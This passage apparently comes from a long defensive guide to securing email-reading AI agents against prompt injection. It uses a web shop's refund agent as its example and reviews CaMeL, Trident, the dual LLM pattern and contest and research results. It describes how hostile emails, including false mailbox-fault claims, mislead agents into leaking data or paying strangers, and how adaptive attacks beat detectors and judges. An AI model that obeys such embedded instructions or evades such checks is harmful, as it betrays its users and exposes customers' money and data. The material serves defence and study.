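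A low failure rate per attempt still matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. At 0.21%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 emails if each attempt were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, and the shop's agent may be easier or harder to attack than OpenAI's test systems. Success rates can also vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

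*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the ranking brittle because models can give too much weight to lower-priority requests. The evaluations it cites date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't cover the newest models.

### False claims in clean, labelled text

All these measures change how an email looks to the model or how the model treats the email's instructions. They can't show whether the email's claims are true. The stranger's story about a failed refund and a new bank account could get through all of them, because it contains no hidden text, invented history or orders to the agent, and paying the stranger would follow the shop's rules.

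The program can help by placing the payment record beside the email. In the labelled example above, the record shows no refund for order 4417, so the stranger's story can't be true. If the shop had paid a refund, the model would need the bank's record to check whether the payment had failed.

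## How can a system be built so that a hostile message does little harm?

However carefully the shop prepares incoming messages, some hostile ones will mislead the model, so the shop also has to limit what its agent can do. OpenAI recommends asking which controls a human employee would need in the same job, such as a software limit on how much a support worker can refund. Nylas applies the same idea to email agents by having the model propose actions and ordinary code decide which ones to carry out.

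### Limiting what the agent can reach and send

An agent with read-only access can read mail but can't send, move or delete it. Fowler describes someone who also cuts the agent off from the internet and has it write proposed replies to a file for review. The file is plain text, so nobody can hide instructions in HTML. If a hostile email misleads this agent, the worst result is a bad draft or a false summary, but a person has to carry out every action.

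Separate mailboxes limit what the agent can read. The shop could give the agent a login for support@shop.example only, and receive supplier invoices, staff mail and password-reset links in other mailboxes. Somebody then has to forward messages that arrive in the wrong mailbox, and the agent can't answer a customer whose question depends on a supplier's email.

A recipient allowlist contains the addresses that the agent may write to. Code checks every To, Cc and Bcc address just before sending and refuses any that isn't on the list. Nylas estimates that most internal agents need fewer than 20 addresses, and also suggests limiting how many emails the agent can send, such as 50 an hour. The shop can't use a fixed list because it gets new customers every day. Its code could instead allow only one recipient per ticket, the address in the order record. A customer who has lost access to that address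 would need help from a clerk.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that an attacker could make an assistant ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. An allowlist that limits the assistant to addresses inside the company wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't check what the email says.

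The agent can also save its replies as drafts for a person to send. Nylas advises developers to leave the sending tool out of such an agent. A clerk can delete a bad draft but can't recall a sent email. Reviewing 200 drafts a day at 30 seconds each would take the shop's clerk an hour and 40 minutes.

Drafts need the same protection against links and remote images as incoming mail, since the agent can put private data in a web address. OpenAI's Safe Url feature looks for requests that would carry information from the conversation to a third party. It either blocks the request or shows the user the data and asks for permission. The shop could block all web access, but its agent would need a separate parcel-tracking tool that accepts only a tracking number.

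Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a misled model could also hide private information in a draft by encoding it in non-printing characters, which even a careful reviewer would miss. The program should therefore remove invisible characters from outgoing mail too.

### Human approval and habit

Asking a person to approve risky actions helps only if the person reads the requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

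To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the result. Anthropic was also making the case for its automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A refund request is easier to understand than a computer command, so a clerk might do better. But the drop during a session is a good reason to ask for approval rarely.

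It may also help to ask a person to approve a whole task instead of each step. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The shop could let its code issue small refunds by fixed rules and ask the manager only about large ones.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for an agent's permissions. It is based partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

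- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties in the same session shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition, so the rule also covers a fraudulent refund in which no data leaves the shop.

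Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant:

| Properties kept | Restriction |
|---|---|
| B and C | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders |
| A and C | The assistant has no private data or access to sensitive systems |
| A and B | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

The shop can't choose its customers, so it can't give up A. Without B, the agent couldn't look up orders. The shop therefore has to restrict C, by having code or a clerk control refunds and replies. Meta's example of a travel assistant restricts C similarly. A person confirms every booking, and the assistant opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself.

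An agent can change which properties it has during a session if the change blocks the attacker's route. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate with the outside before it opens internal systems.

Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent false information in an agent's answers, and that a design can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. The first option in the table also lets in a stranger's text if a trusted sender forwards it.

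### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they recommend building agents for particular jobs. They describe six patterns, each of which gives up some flexibility:

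| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if the email is the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of a reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no. A later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own message |
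| Dual LLM | One model reads outside text and another uses the tools | Falsify the values that the first model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside data | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context-minimization | The program removes the original request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, because none is likely to be enough alone. The shop could use an action-selector to handle requests and context-minimization to write replies, so the model writing them never sees the customer's email.

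### Separating reading from acting

The dual LLM pattern needs a model that can read email but can't do anything else. *SPA* (2026) describes a system with such a reader. The reader has no tools and no memory of the overall plan, and its answer must fit a schema, a fixed description of the fields and their permitted values. The shop's schema might be:

```
request:       refund | missing_refund | delivery | other
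order_number:  whole number
damaged:       yes | no
```

Software can enforce the schema while the model writes by allowing only tokens that keep the answer valid. Even if a hostile email completely controls the model reading it, the email can determine only a request type, a number, and a yes or no. None of these fields can carry an instruction to another model, but a free-text `summary` field could, so the shop should leave it out unless only people will read it.

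Some jobs do need free text. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a way to handle it without showing it to the model that has the tools. A "quarantined" model reads the email and stores its output in a variable, such as `$VAR1`. A "privileged" model can then send an ordinary program a request to save `$VAR1` as a note on the ticket. The program inserts the text when it carries out the request, so the privileged model never reads it.

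The attacker can still influence what the variable contains. Suppose the privileged model has the quarantined model extract the customer's email address into `$VAR1`, then sends order details to that address. If a hostile email makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, the details go to the attacker, even though the privileged model followed its plan exactly.

### How CaMeL tracks values

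In 2025, Google DeepMind presented a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before any model reads outside data, then checks where each value came from and where it may go. Willison welcomed CaMeL partly because it addressed a flaw in his own pattern.

Suppose a clerk asks CaMeL to send Dana Reyes the document she requested. In simplified form, the privileged model might write this program:

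```
customer = find_customer("Dana Reyes")
email    = latest_email(customer)
name     = reader("Which document does she ask for?", email)
file     = find_file(name)
send(to=customer.address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin and the people who may read it. The labels show that `customer.address` came from the shop's database and that `name` came from an email. If the email makes the reader return the name of the shop's full customer list, the program finds that file and tries to send it. But the file's label allows only staff to read it, so the interpreter does not send it.

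The fixed program stops the email from adding a new step, and the labels limit the damage from a false value in an existing step. But somebody has to write the rules for the labels, and if those rules let Dana read every receipt, a hostile email could still get another customer's receipt sent to her.

### CaMeL's results and its critics

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging accounts. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. These figures come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, who work for LaunchSafe, which is building similar security tools.

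Later tests confirm the security result but show a larger drop in completed tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which adapts its attacks to each defence, found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but CaMeL also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models tested. *Trident* (2026), which also presents a competing system, reports that no attack on CaMeL succeeded with GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its tests without attacks, these models completed only 42% and 46% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL, compared with 83% and 87% without a defence. The original 77% came from a different model, o3, which may explain part of the gap.

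CaMeL does worse when the agent has to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six such tasks in AgentDojo, while *Trident* counts 20 under a broader definition. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn's own benchmark require new planning and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in on a checkout page. CaMeL and other systems that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an agent without a defence.

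Information can also leak from CaMeL through side channels, which reveal data indirectly. Suppose a program stops with an error if a customer's account is overdue, and otherwise contacts an outside server. The server's owner can learn whether the account is overdue from whether the program contacts the server, even though the program never sends the account data. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks, one of them through errors.

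Finally, a fixed plan can contain a step that an attacker can exploit. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model had to write a plan with many branches because it had no access to the screen. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could make the agent click on it, because the plan included a step for closing such notices.

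Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The shop would have the same problem if its plan included a branch for repeating failed refunds, because an email falsely claiming that a refund had failed could trigger that branch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that also restricts what each branch can do, including where it can send data. The shop could restrict its refund branch to paying only the customer's original card.

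### When an email has to decide what happens

An open-ended assistant sometimes has to do what a message says. A user might ask it to add any meeting requested in an email to the calendar, or to deal with whatever a caterer needs. A plan written before the assistant reads the email can't include tasks that only the email mentions. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for defences of this kind.

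One reply is that most assistants don't need this freedom. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant should take instructions from its user, and that untrusted mail should very rarely decide which actions it takes. The assistant's plan can still include loops and choices, for example to notify everyone the user meets regularly. This approach works for a job with a few known requests, such as the shop's, but it doesn't help the user with the caterer.

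*Trident* lets an email influence the plan by a measured amount. It uses three models. A planner chooses actions without reading untrusted text, a reader answers the planner's questions about the text, and a third model writes the task's security rules before the email is read. Ordinary code checks everything the models produce and asks the user about actions that the task's rules don't cover. An administrator's rules set limits that the user can't override.

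The code measures influence in bits. An answer with *n* possible values counts as log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer counts as one bit and a choice among four request types counts as two. If the shop lets the reader name any of 10,000 orders, the answer counts as about 13.3 bits, but limiting the reader to the sender's own three orders or "none" reduces that to two.

The administrator sets a budget *β* for these answers and a second budget *σ* for feedback, such as whether a tool call succeeded. If everything else stays the same, an attacker can cause at most 2^(*β*+*σ*) different sequences of visible actions. If both budgets are zero, the email can't affect the sequence.

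This limit is proven, but it can be loose. A typical run on *Trident*'s own benchmark used about 24 bits or more, and with 24 bits an attacker could choose among as many as 16.8 million sequences. Even a single bit is enough to select a harmful action if the rules permit it. The budgets were also too large to stop any run in the main tests, so the results came from hiding the text, enforcing the rules and asking the user.

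That benchmark has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on the outside content. The table gives the results under attack and also includes FIDES, another system that labels data and hides untrusted values from the planner. Some systems could request approval, and the test granted every request.

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Attacks succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks succeeded, Sonnet 4.5 |
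|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

CaMeL scored low mostly because it blocked calls that depended on untrusted data, even when they contained nothing from the attacker. This happened in 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1. The test deliberately used older models because the newest ones resist many of the benchmark's attacks without any defence.

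If the user had refused every approval request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on Trident would have succeeded. But only about 6% to 9% of its approval requests showed such an action, and people who approve mostly harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Trident also completed only 22% to 41% of the tasks in which the email determined which actions to take. *Trident* concludes that no rule can always distinguish the user's intention from an attacker's when the user gives an instruction such as "do what Jane's email says".

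### The shop's agent with every permission

The shop can restrict its agent more tightly because customers ask for only a few kinds of help. One misleading email can be used to compare two designs. A stranger posing as Dana Reyes sets the reply address to dana@post.example and falsely claims that a refund for order 4417 failed and that Dana has a new bank account. The email also asks the shop to confirm the delivery address.

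In the first design, the agent can search the whole mailbox, look up any order, refund any amount to any account and write to anyone. A good model may notice that the shop never issued a refund. If it believes the story anyway, nothing else stops these steps:

1. The agent looks up order 4417 and receives Dana's name, home address and purchase details.
2. It calls the refund tool with the stranger's account number. The model also supplies the amount, so the stranger could receive €450 as easily as the kettle's price of €45.
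3. It sends Dana's home address to dana@post.example.

A more ambitious message could have the agent search for other customers' orders and include them in the reply.

### The shop's pipeline

In the second design, a model only reads the message. It has no tools and fills in the schema with `missing_refund`, `4417` and `no`. There is no field for a bank account or a reply address, so the stranger's values go no further. Ordinary code then looks up the order and applies the shop's rules:

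```
order = find_order(order_number)

if order is missing:                           send_to_person()
else if sender does not match order.customer:  send_to_person()
else if request is not "refund":               send_to_person()
else if damaged is "no":                       send_to_person()
else if order.refund_issued:                   send_to_person()
else if received over 30 days after delivery:  send_to_person()
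else if order.price > €100:                    send_to_person()
else if refunds_today >= 10:                   send_to_person()
else: refund(order.price, to=order.payment_method)
```

The sender matches only if the shop's own server recorded a DMARC pass and the full From address is the one in the order record. The stranger's message fails this test and goes to a clerk. If the stranger had broken into Dana's mailbox, the message would pass the sender test but fail the next one, because the request isn't for an ordinary refund.

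The two designs therefore permit very different results:

| Stranger's aim | Agent with every permission | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Money in a new account | The agent can pay any account | The code pays only the original payment method |
| A larger refund | The model chooses the amount | The code takes the price from the order |
| Dana's home address | The agent can send it to anyone | The code sends a standard reply to the address in the order record |
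| Other customers' data | The agent can search for it | The reader sees one message and has no search tool |

The clerk sees the order record, the rule that stopped the refund, and the original message as plain text. A clerk can believe a false story too, so the clerk's refund tool should have the same restriction on where money goes. Dana would have to log in to change her payment details.

The pipeline handles fewer messages automatically. Dana's genuine refund request would also go to the clerk if her mail service hadn't set up a signature for reyes.example. So would a request to exchange the kettle for a blue one. The shop could run the pipeline for a few weeks without letting it issue refunds, and count how many messages it would have sent to a person.

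### False values that pass every check

A verified customer can falsely claim that a kettle arrived broken. The reader correctly returns `refund`, `4417` and `yes`, and the code pays €45. The customer doesn't need prompt injection for this, and a human clerk might make the same decision. The shop could ask for a photograph or require the customer to return the kettle, but honest customers would then wait longer for their money.

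The reader can also return a wrong value because of hostile text or an ordinary mistake. If it returns 4471 instead of 4417, the sender check stops the refund unless both orders belong to the same customer. Limiting the reader to the sender's orders would prevent it from returning any other number, but it could still choose the wrong order from that list.

The code allows at most ten automatic refunds a day of up to €100 each, so the pipeline can't pay out more than €1,000 a day, even if attackers control every answer from the reader. They would also need verified addresses and real orders, and the money would go back to the original payment methods. Dishonest customers could still use up the ten refunds early in the day, which would send everyone else's requests to the clerk.

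Attackers could also flood the clerk with exceptions, since any message that fails a check becomes one. After 50 exceptions, the clerk may approve the next one out of habit. The shop can group messages about the same order and limit how many exceptions one sender can create. It shouldn't add a category that deletes mail without a person seeing it, because hostile text quoted in a supplier's warning could make the reader choose that category for the warning.

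## How often do attacks by email succeed in tests and in practice?

Published success rates for prompt injection by email range from under 1% to 100%, partly because researchers count different things. If an attacker sends a shop 100 hostile emails to get a refund and one of them works, the success rate per email is 1%, even though the attacker got the refund.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

The results of Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest look different when counted by message than when counted by attacker. The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Abdelnabi and colleagues collected 461,640 entries, 208,095 of them distinct, from 839 participants.

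Each entry was an email with a subject and a body. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about it. To succeed, an entry had to reach the model, avoid detection and make the assistant send specific text to a specific address. In one setting, the text had to include a profit forecast from another email. The assistant used Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini. Participants knew which defence they faced, learned which steps had worked and could try again without penalty, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers.

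In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 entries completed every step, or 0.8%. Teams did much better because they could keep trying. The table shows how many of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini in the profit forecast setting eventually succeeded:

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads the email | 44% |
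| Large model as a judge | 32% |
| All of these together | 17% |

When the organisers reran the judge on working first-phase attacks, it caught over 99% of them, yet almost a third of the teams got past it in this setting. Across all settings, teams that beat the judge made an average of 506 attempts before their first success, compared with 89 for teams that beat the text classifier. A good detector mainly increases the number of messages a persistent attacker has to send. The number of attempts varied widely, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded.

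In the second phase, nobody successfully attacked GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were on. The organisers had updated the detectors, added defensive instructions and blocked close copies of earlier attacks at the same time, so they can't tell which change helped most.

GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack when it read only two emails. This somewhat supports giving the shop's agent a fresh context for each message. But the hostile email also came last in that setting, so the shorter context may not fully explain the result.

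Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed contest emails against other models without adapting them. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on several older benchmarks, which use a small number of attack templates. A low failure rate on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles emails written by inventive people.

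The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks using techniques from the contest. These succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Nobody refined them after a failure, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

### Messages that report a false mailbox fault

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, tested agents built with four existing frameworks, toolkits that connect language models to mailboxes and other services. In their messages, they claimed that the mailbox had a technical fault and presented the action the attacker wanted as the repair. An agent that treated the claim as true could carry out the action and still appear to be working on its user's request.

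The paper's 2026 revision reports 480 controlled trials. The attacks had four goals: sending private mail to the attacker, sending phishing emails to the victim's contacts, showing the user false information, and deleting mail or filling the drafts folder. For each goal and each of six models, a language model wrote five messages, and the researchers ran each message on all four frameworks. They counted a trial as a success only if they could observe the effect, such as a private email arriving in the attacker's account.

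They compared these messages with other kinds of attack:

| Type of message | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Orders based on four standard templates | 4.58% to 8.13% |
| Written by a language model that was told only the goal | 14.38% |
| Written by a language model in the role of a mail administrator | 22.50% |
| Found by TAP, the best of three automated search methods | 33.13% |
| False mailbox fault | 73.54% |

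The attack's success depended mostly on the false fault. When Wu and colleagues removed it but kept the rest of the message, the success rate fell to 23%. The complete attack's success rate ranged from 57.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% against DeepSeek-V3.2.

The comparison probably understates what automated search can do, because the researchers prepared the TAP attacks on an older open model and didn't refine them against the agents they were testing.

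The attack failed in 127 trials. The model rejected the claimed fault or the proposed repair in 48 of them, and refused or asked for confirmation in 28. In another 25, the agent completed only part of the attack or used a tool incorrectly. A more capable agent might have finished some of those attacks, so not every failure shows that the model resisted the attack.

The 480 trials used only 120 different messages, so they provide less independent evidence than 480 different messages would. The six models tested are also older than the current leading models. Ordinary mail filters might not have helped, because four popular spam and phishing classifiers flagged only 5% to 9% of the messages.

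### The field test on 63 applications

Wu and colleagues also tested 63 existing email applications. They found 104 candidates on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish software and models, and kept those they could get working with a test mailbox. Results from these applications may not apply to large commercial services such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The researchers used their own accounts and invented emails. In each test, they tried to make the application reveal a billing email and kept sending attacks until one worked. They tested every application with six models on Gmail, then tested the compatible applications with GPT-5.2 on ten mail services.

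Every combination was eventually hijacked, after an average of 1.84 attempts in the Gmail tests and 1.89 in the tests across services. All 63 applications were counted as vulnerable because one successful message was enough, even if the nine before it had failed. In the Gmail tests, 378 of 696 messages worked, or about 54%. The same goal had a 77% success rate in the controlled trials.

Of the 63 applications, 57 could act without asking the user to confirm each step. The other six required confirmation for sensitive actions, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how their attack got past this step. If a tester approved the action, the results for those six reflect the tester's decision more than the application's behavior.

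Wu and colleagues contacted the developers of the four frameworks and the 63 applications. All four framework developers and 18 application developers acknowledged the risk. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, the standard labels for publicly recorded vulnerabilities. None of those vulnerabilities had a fix when the revised paper appeared, so the researchers withheld the identifiers to avoid helping attackers find the flaws.

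### Checking the claim with the mail server

Most general defences did little against the false fault. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded in another 480 trials with each defence:

| Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.54% |
| Four general prompt and input measures, including a form of spotlighting | 71.25% to 72.92% |
| Two general detectors that use a language model | 70.21% to 71.04% |
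| Instructions not to act on unverified claims about the mailbox | 60.63% |
| AlignmentCheck | 37.50% |
| Progent | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard | 0% |

AlignmentCheck reviews the agent's reasoning and next action, and blocks the action if it seems to depart from the user's goal. Progent uses rules about which tools and values the user's task permits. Both can stop an action that clearly doesn't belong to the task, but neither checks whether the mailbox has a fault.

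EmailStateGuard, which Wu and colleagues developed, does check. Suppose an email tells the shop's agent that the mailbox is full and that it must delete old messages. Before the agent can do so, the program takes these steps:

1. It logs in to the mail server and asks how much storage the mailbox has used, if the server offers that information.
2. If the answer contradicts the email, it blocks the deletion.
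3. If the mailbox really is full, it checks whether the user's task allows the deletion and whether deleting those messages is a reasonable response.

The last step is necessary because a real fault can serve as a pretext. For example, a full mailbox doesn't justify sending a backup to an unknown address.

Wu and colleagues report no test in which attackers adapted their messages to EmailStateGuard. Rewording an email wouldn't change the server's storage figures, so the check should be harder to evade than a text classifier. But an attacker could fill the mailbox first to make the email's claim about storage true, which would leave only the last step to stop the attack. The program also checks claims about failed mail by searching the mailbox for delivery reports. An attacker can send a forged report, and the paper doesn't explain how the program would detect the forgery.

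The check also covers only claims about the mailbox, so it wouldn't help with the stranger's story about a failed refund.

Even if attackers don't adapt to the defense, zero successes in 480 independent trials would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.8%. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often EmailStateGuard blocks legitimate actions, which matters because a program that blocked every action would also have a 0% attack success rate.

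### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and 11 other defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several messages, runs them against the defended system, scores the results and uses the best messages to write the next set. The earlier evaluations that produced the near-zero rates mostly used either a fixed collection of old attacks or a general search method that ignored the defence.

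One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the outside text probably caused it, and MELON blocks the call. Attacks developed without information about this method succeeded 76% of the time. When the attack program had information about how MELON works, it generated messages that made the agent behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

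Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tests, the participants together beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. A company that tests its agent only with automated tools may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to the shop would lack, including large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, a detector's confidence scores. The 12 defences relied on influencing the model or detecting attacks. None limited what a misled model can do, as CaMeL does, so the results don't show that adaptive attacks would defeat such a system.

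### Figures from AI companies

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts the attacker had. OpenAI gives both for GPT-6 Astra, using 1,810 attacks from contests run by Gray Swan. The table also includes Gray Swan results for Anthropic's models, as reported by The Decoder, and the test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat described:

| Model and test | Attempts | Attacker succeeded at least once |
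|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The Gray Swan results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which company's models are safer. OpenAI's test covered coding, tool use and computer control, not just email. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is more informative because OpenAI tested both models on the same benchmark.

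Success rates also depend on the choice of attacks. GPT-6 Astra failed 0.21% of the time in OpenAI's own automated test. At that rate, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% in the Gray Swan test, probably because the contest attacks were harder to resist.

Newer models aren't more resistant to prompt injection in every test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this under a reassuring headline. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark.

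The figures for Google's models are from 2025 and may not apply to Gemini 4, which Google has since released. Google ran its own tests of Gemini 2.5. Nasr and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each hostile message has a 1% chance of success, whatever happened to the others. The chance that one message fails is 99%, and the chance that 100 messages all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success. For a success probability *p* and *n* messages, the formula is:

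```
chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

| Chance per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If the shop receives one hostile message every ten days, it gets about 37 a year. If each message has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 31%. A persistent attacker could send 37 messages in an afternoon.

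The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. An attack on Claude Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, so the formula predicts a 78.6% chance of success within eight attempts. In the test, reaching that chance took 200 attempts. The model probably resisted some kinds of attack almost every time and was weak against others, so repeating a failed attack added little.

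An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. The LLMail-Inject teams could change their emails after each attempt, as Radware's researchers did with ShadowLeak.

Attacks on different organisations aren't independent. If 1,000 shops use the same model with similar instructions, an email that works at one may work at nearly all. A 1% average success rate could then mean most attacks fail everywhere and a few succeed almost everywhere.

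The formula also does not include the harm from each successful attack, which would be much smaller with the shop's pipeline than with the agent that has every permission.

### Demonstrations, attempts and victims

Researchers have shown that these attacks can work on real products. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the attack on Superhuman all led vendors to change their services, and Wu and colleagues' field test adds evidence from many smaller applications. These demonstrations do not show that criminals have used the attacks.

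There is also evidence of attempts in real email, such as the phishing campaigns that Sublime Security and Barracuda described in October 2026. The published accounts don't give the number of agents that read the hidden instructions, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

Evidence of victims is much weaker. The accounts of EchoLeak and the October campaigns don't identify an organisation that lost money or data because its agent followed instructions in an email. By contrast, the file name flaw in Barracuda's gateway had many confirmed victims. Most documented harm from malicious email still comes from flaws in ordinary software and from deceiving people.

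Some victims may remain unidentified. A company that scans incoming mail can find a hostile message but usually can't see what an agent did after reading it. The agent's actions may also look normal because it uses its owner's account and permissions.

Attackers may also have had little reason to use prompt injection so far. They usually can't tell from an email address whether an agent reads the mail or what tools it has, while an ordinary fake invoice can work wherever a person reads it. This could change as more companies let agents handle payments.

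The shop can make an attack easier to detect by recording which messages were in the agent's context before each refund or reply. If a customer reports a missing refund, a clerk could use this record to trace the payment to the email that caused it, and then search for other messages from the same attacker.
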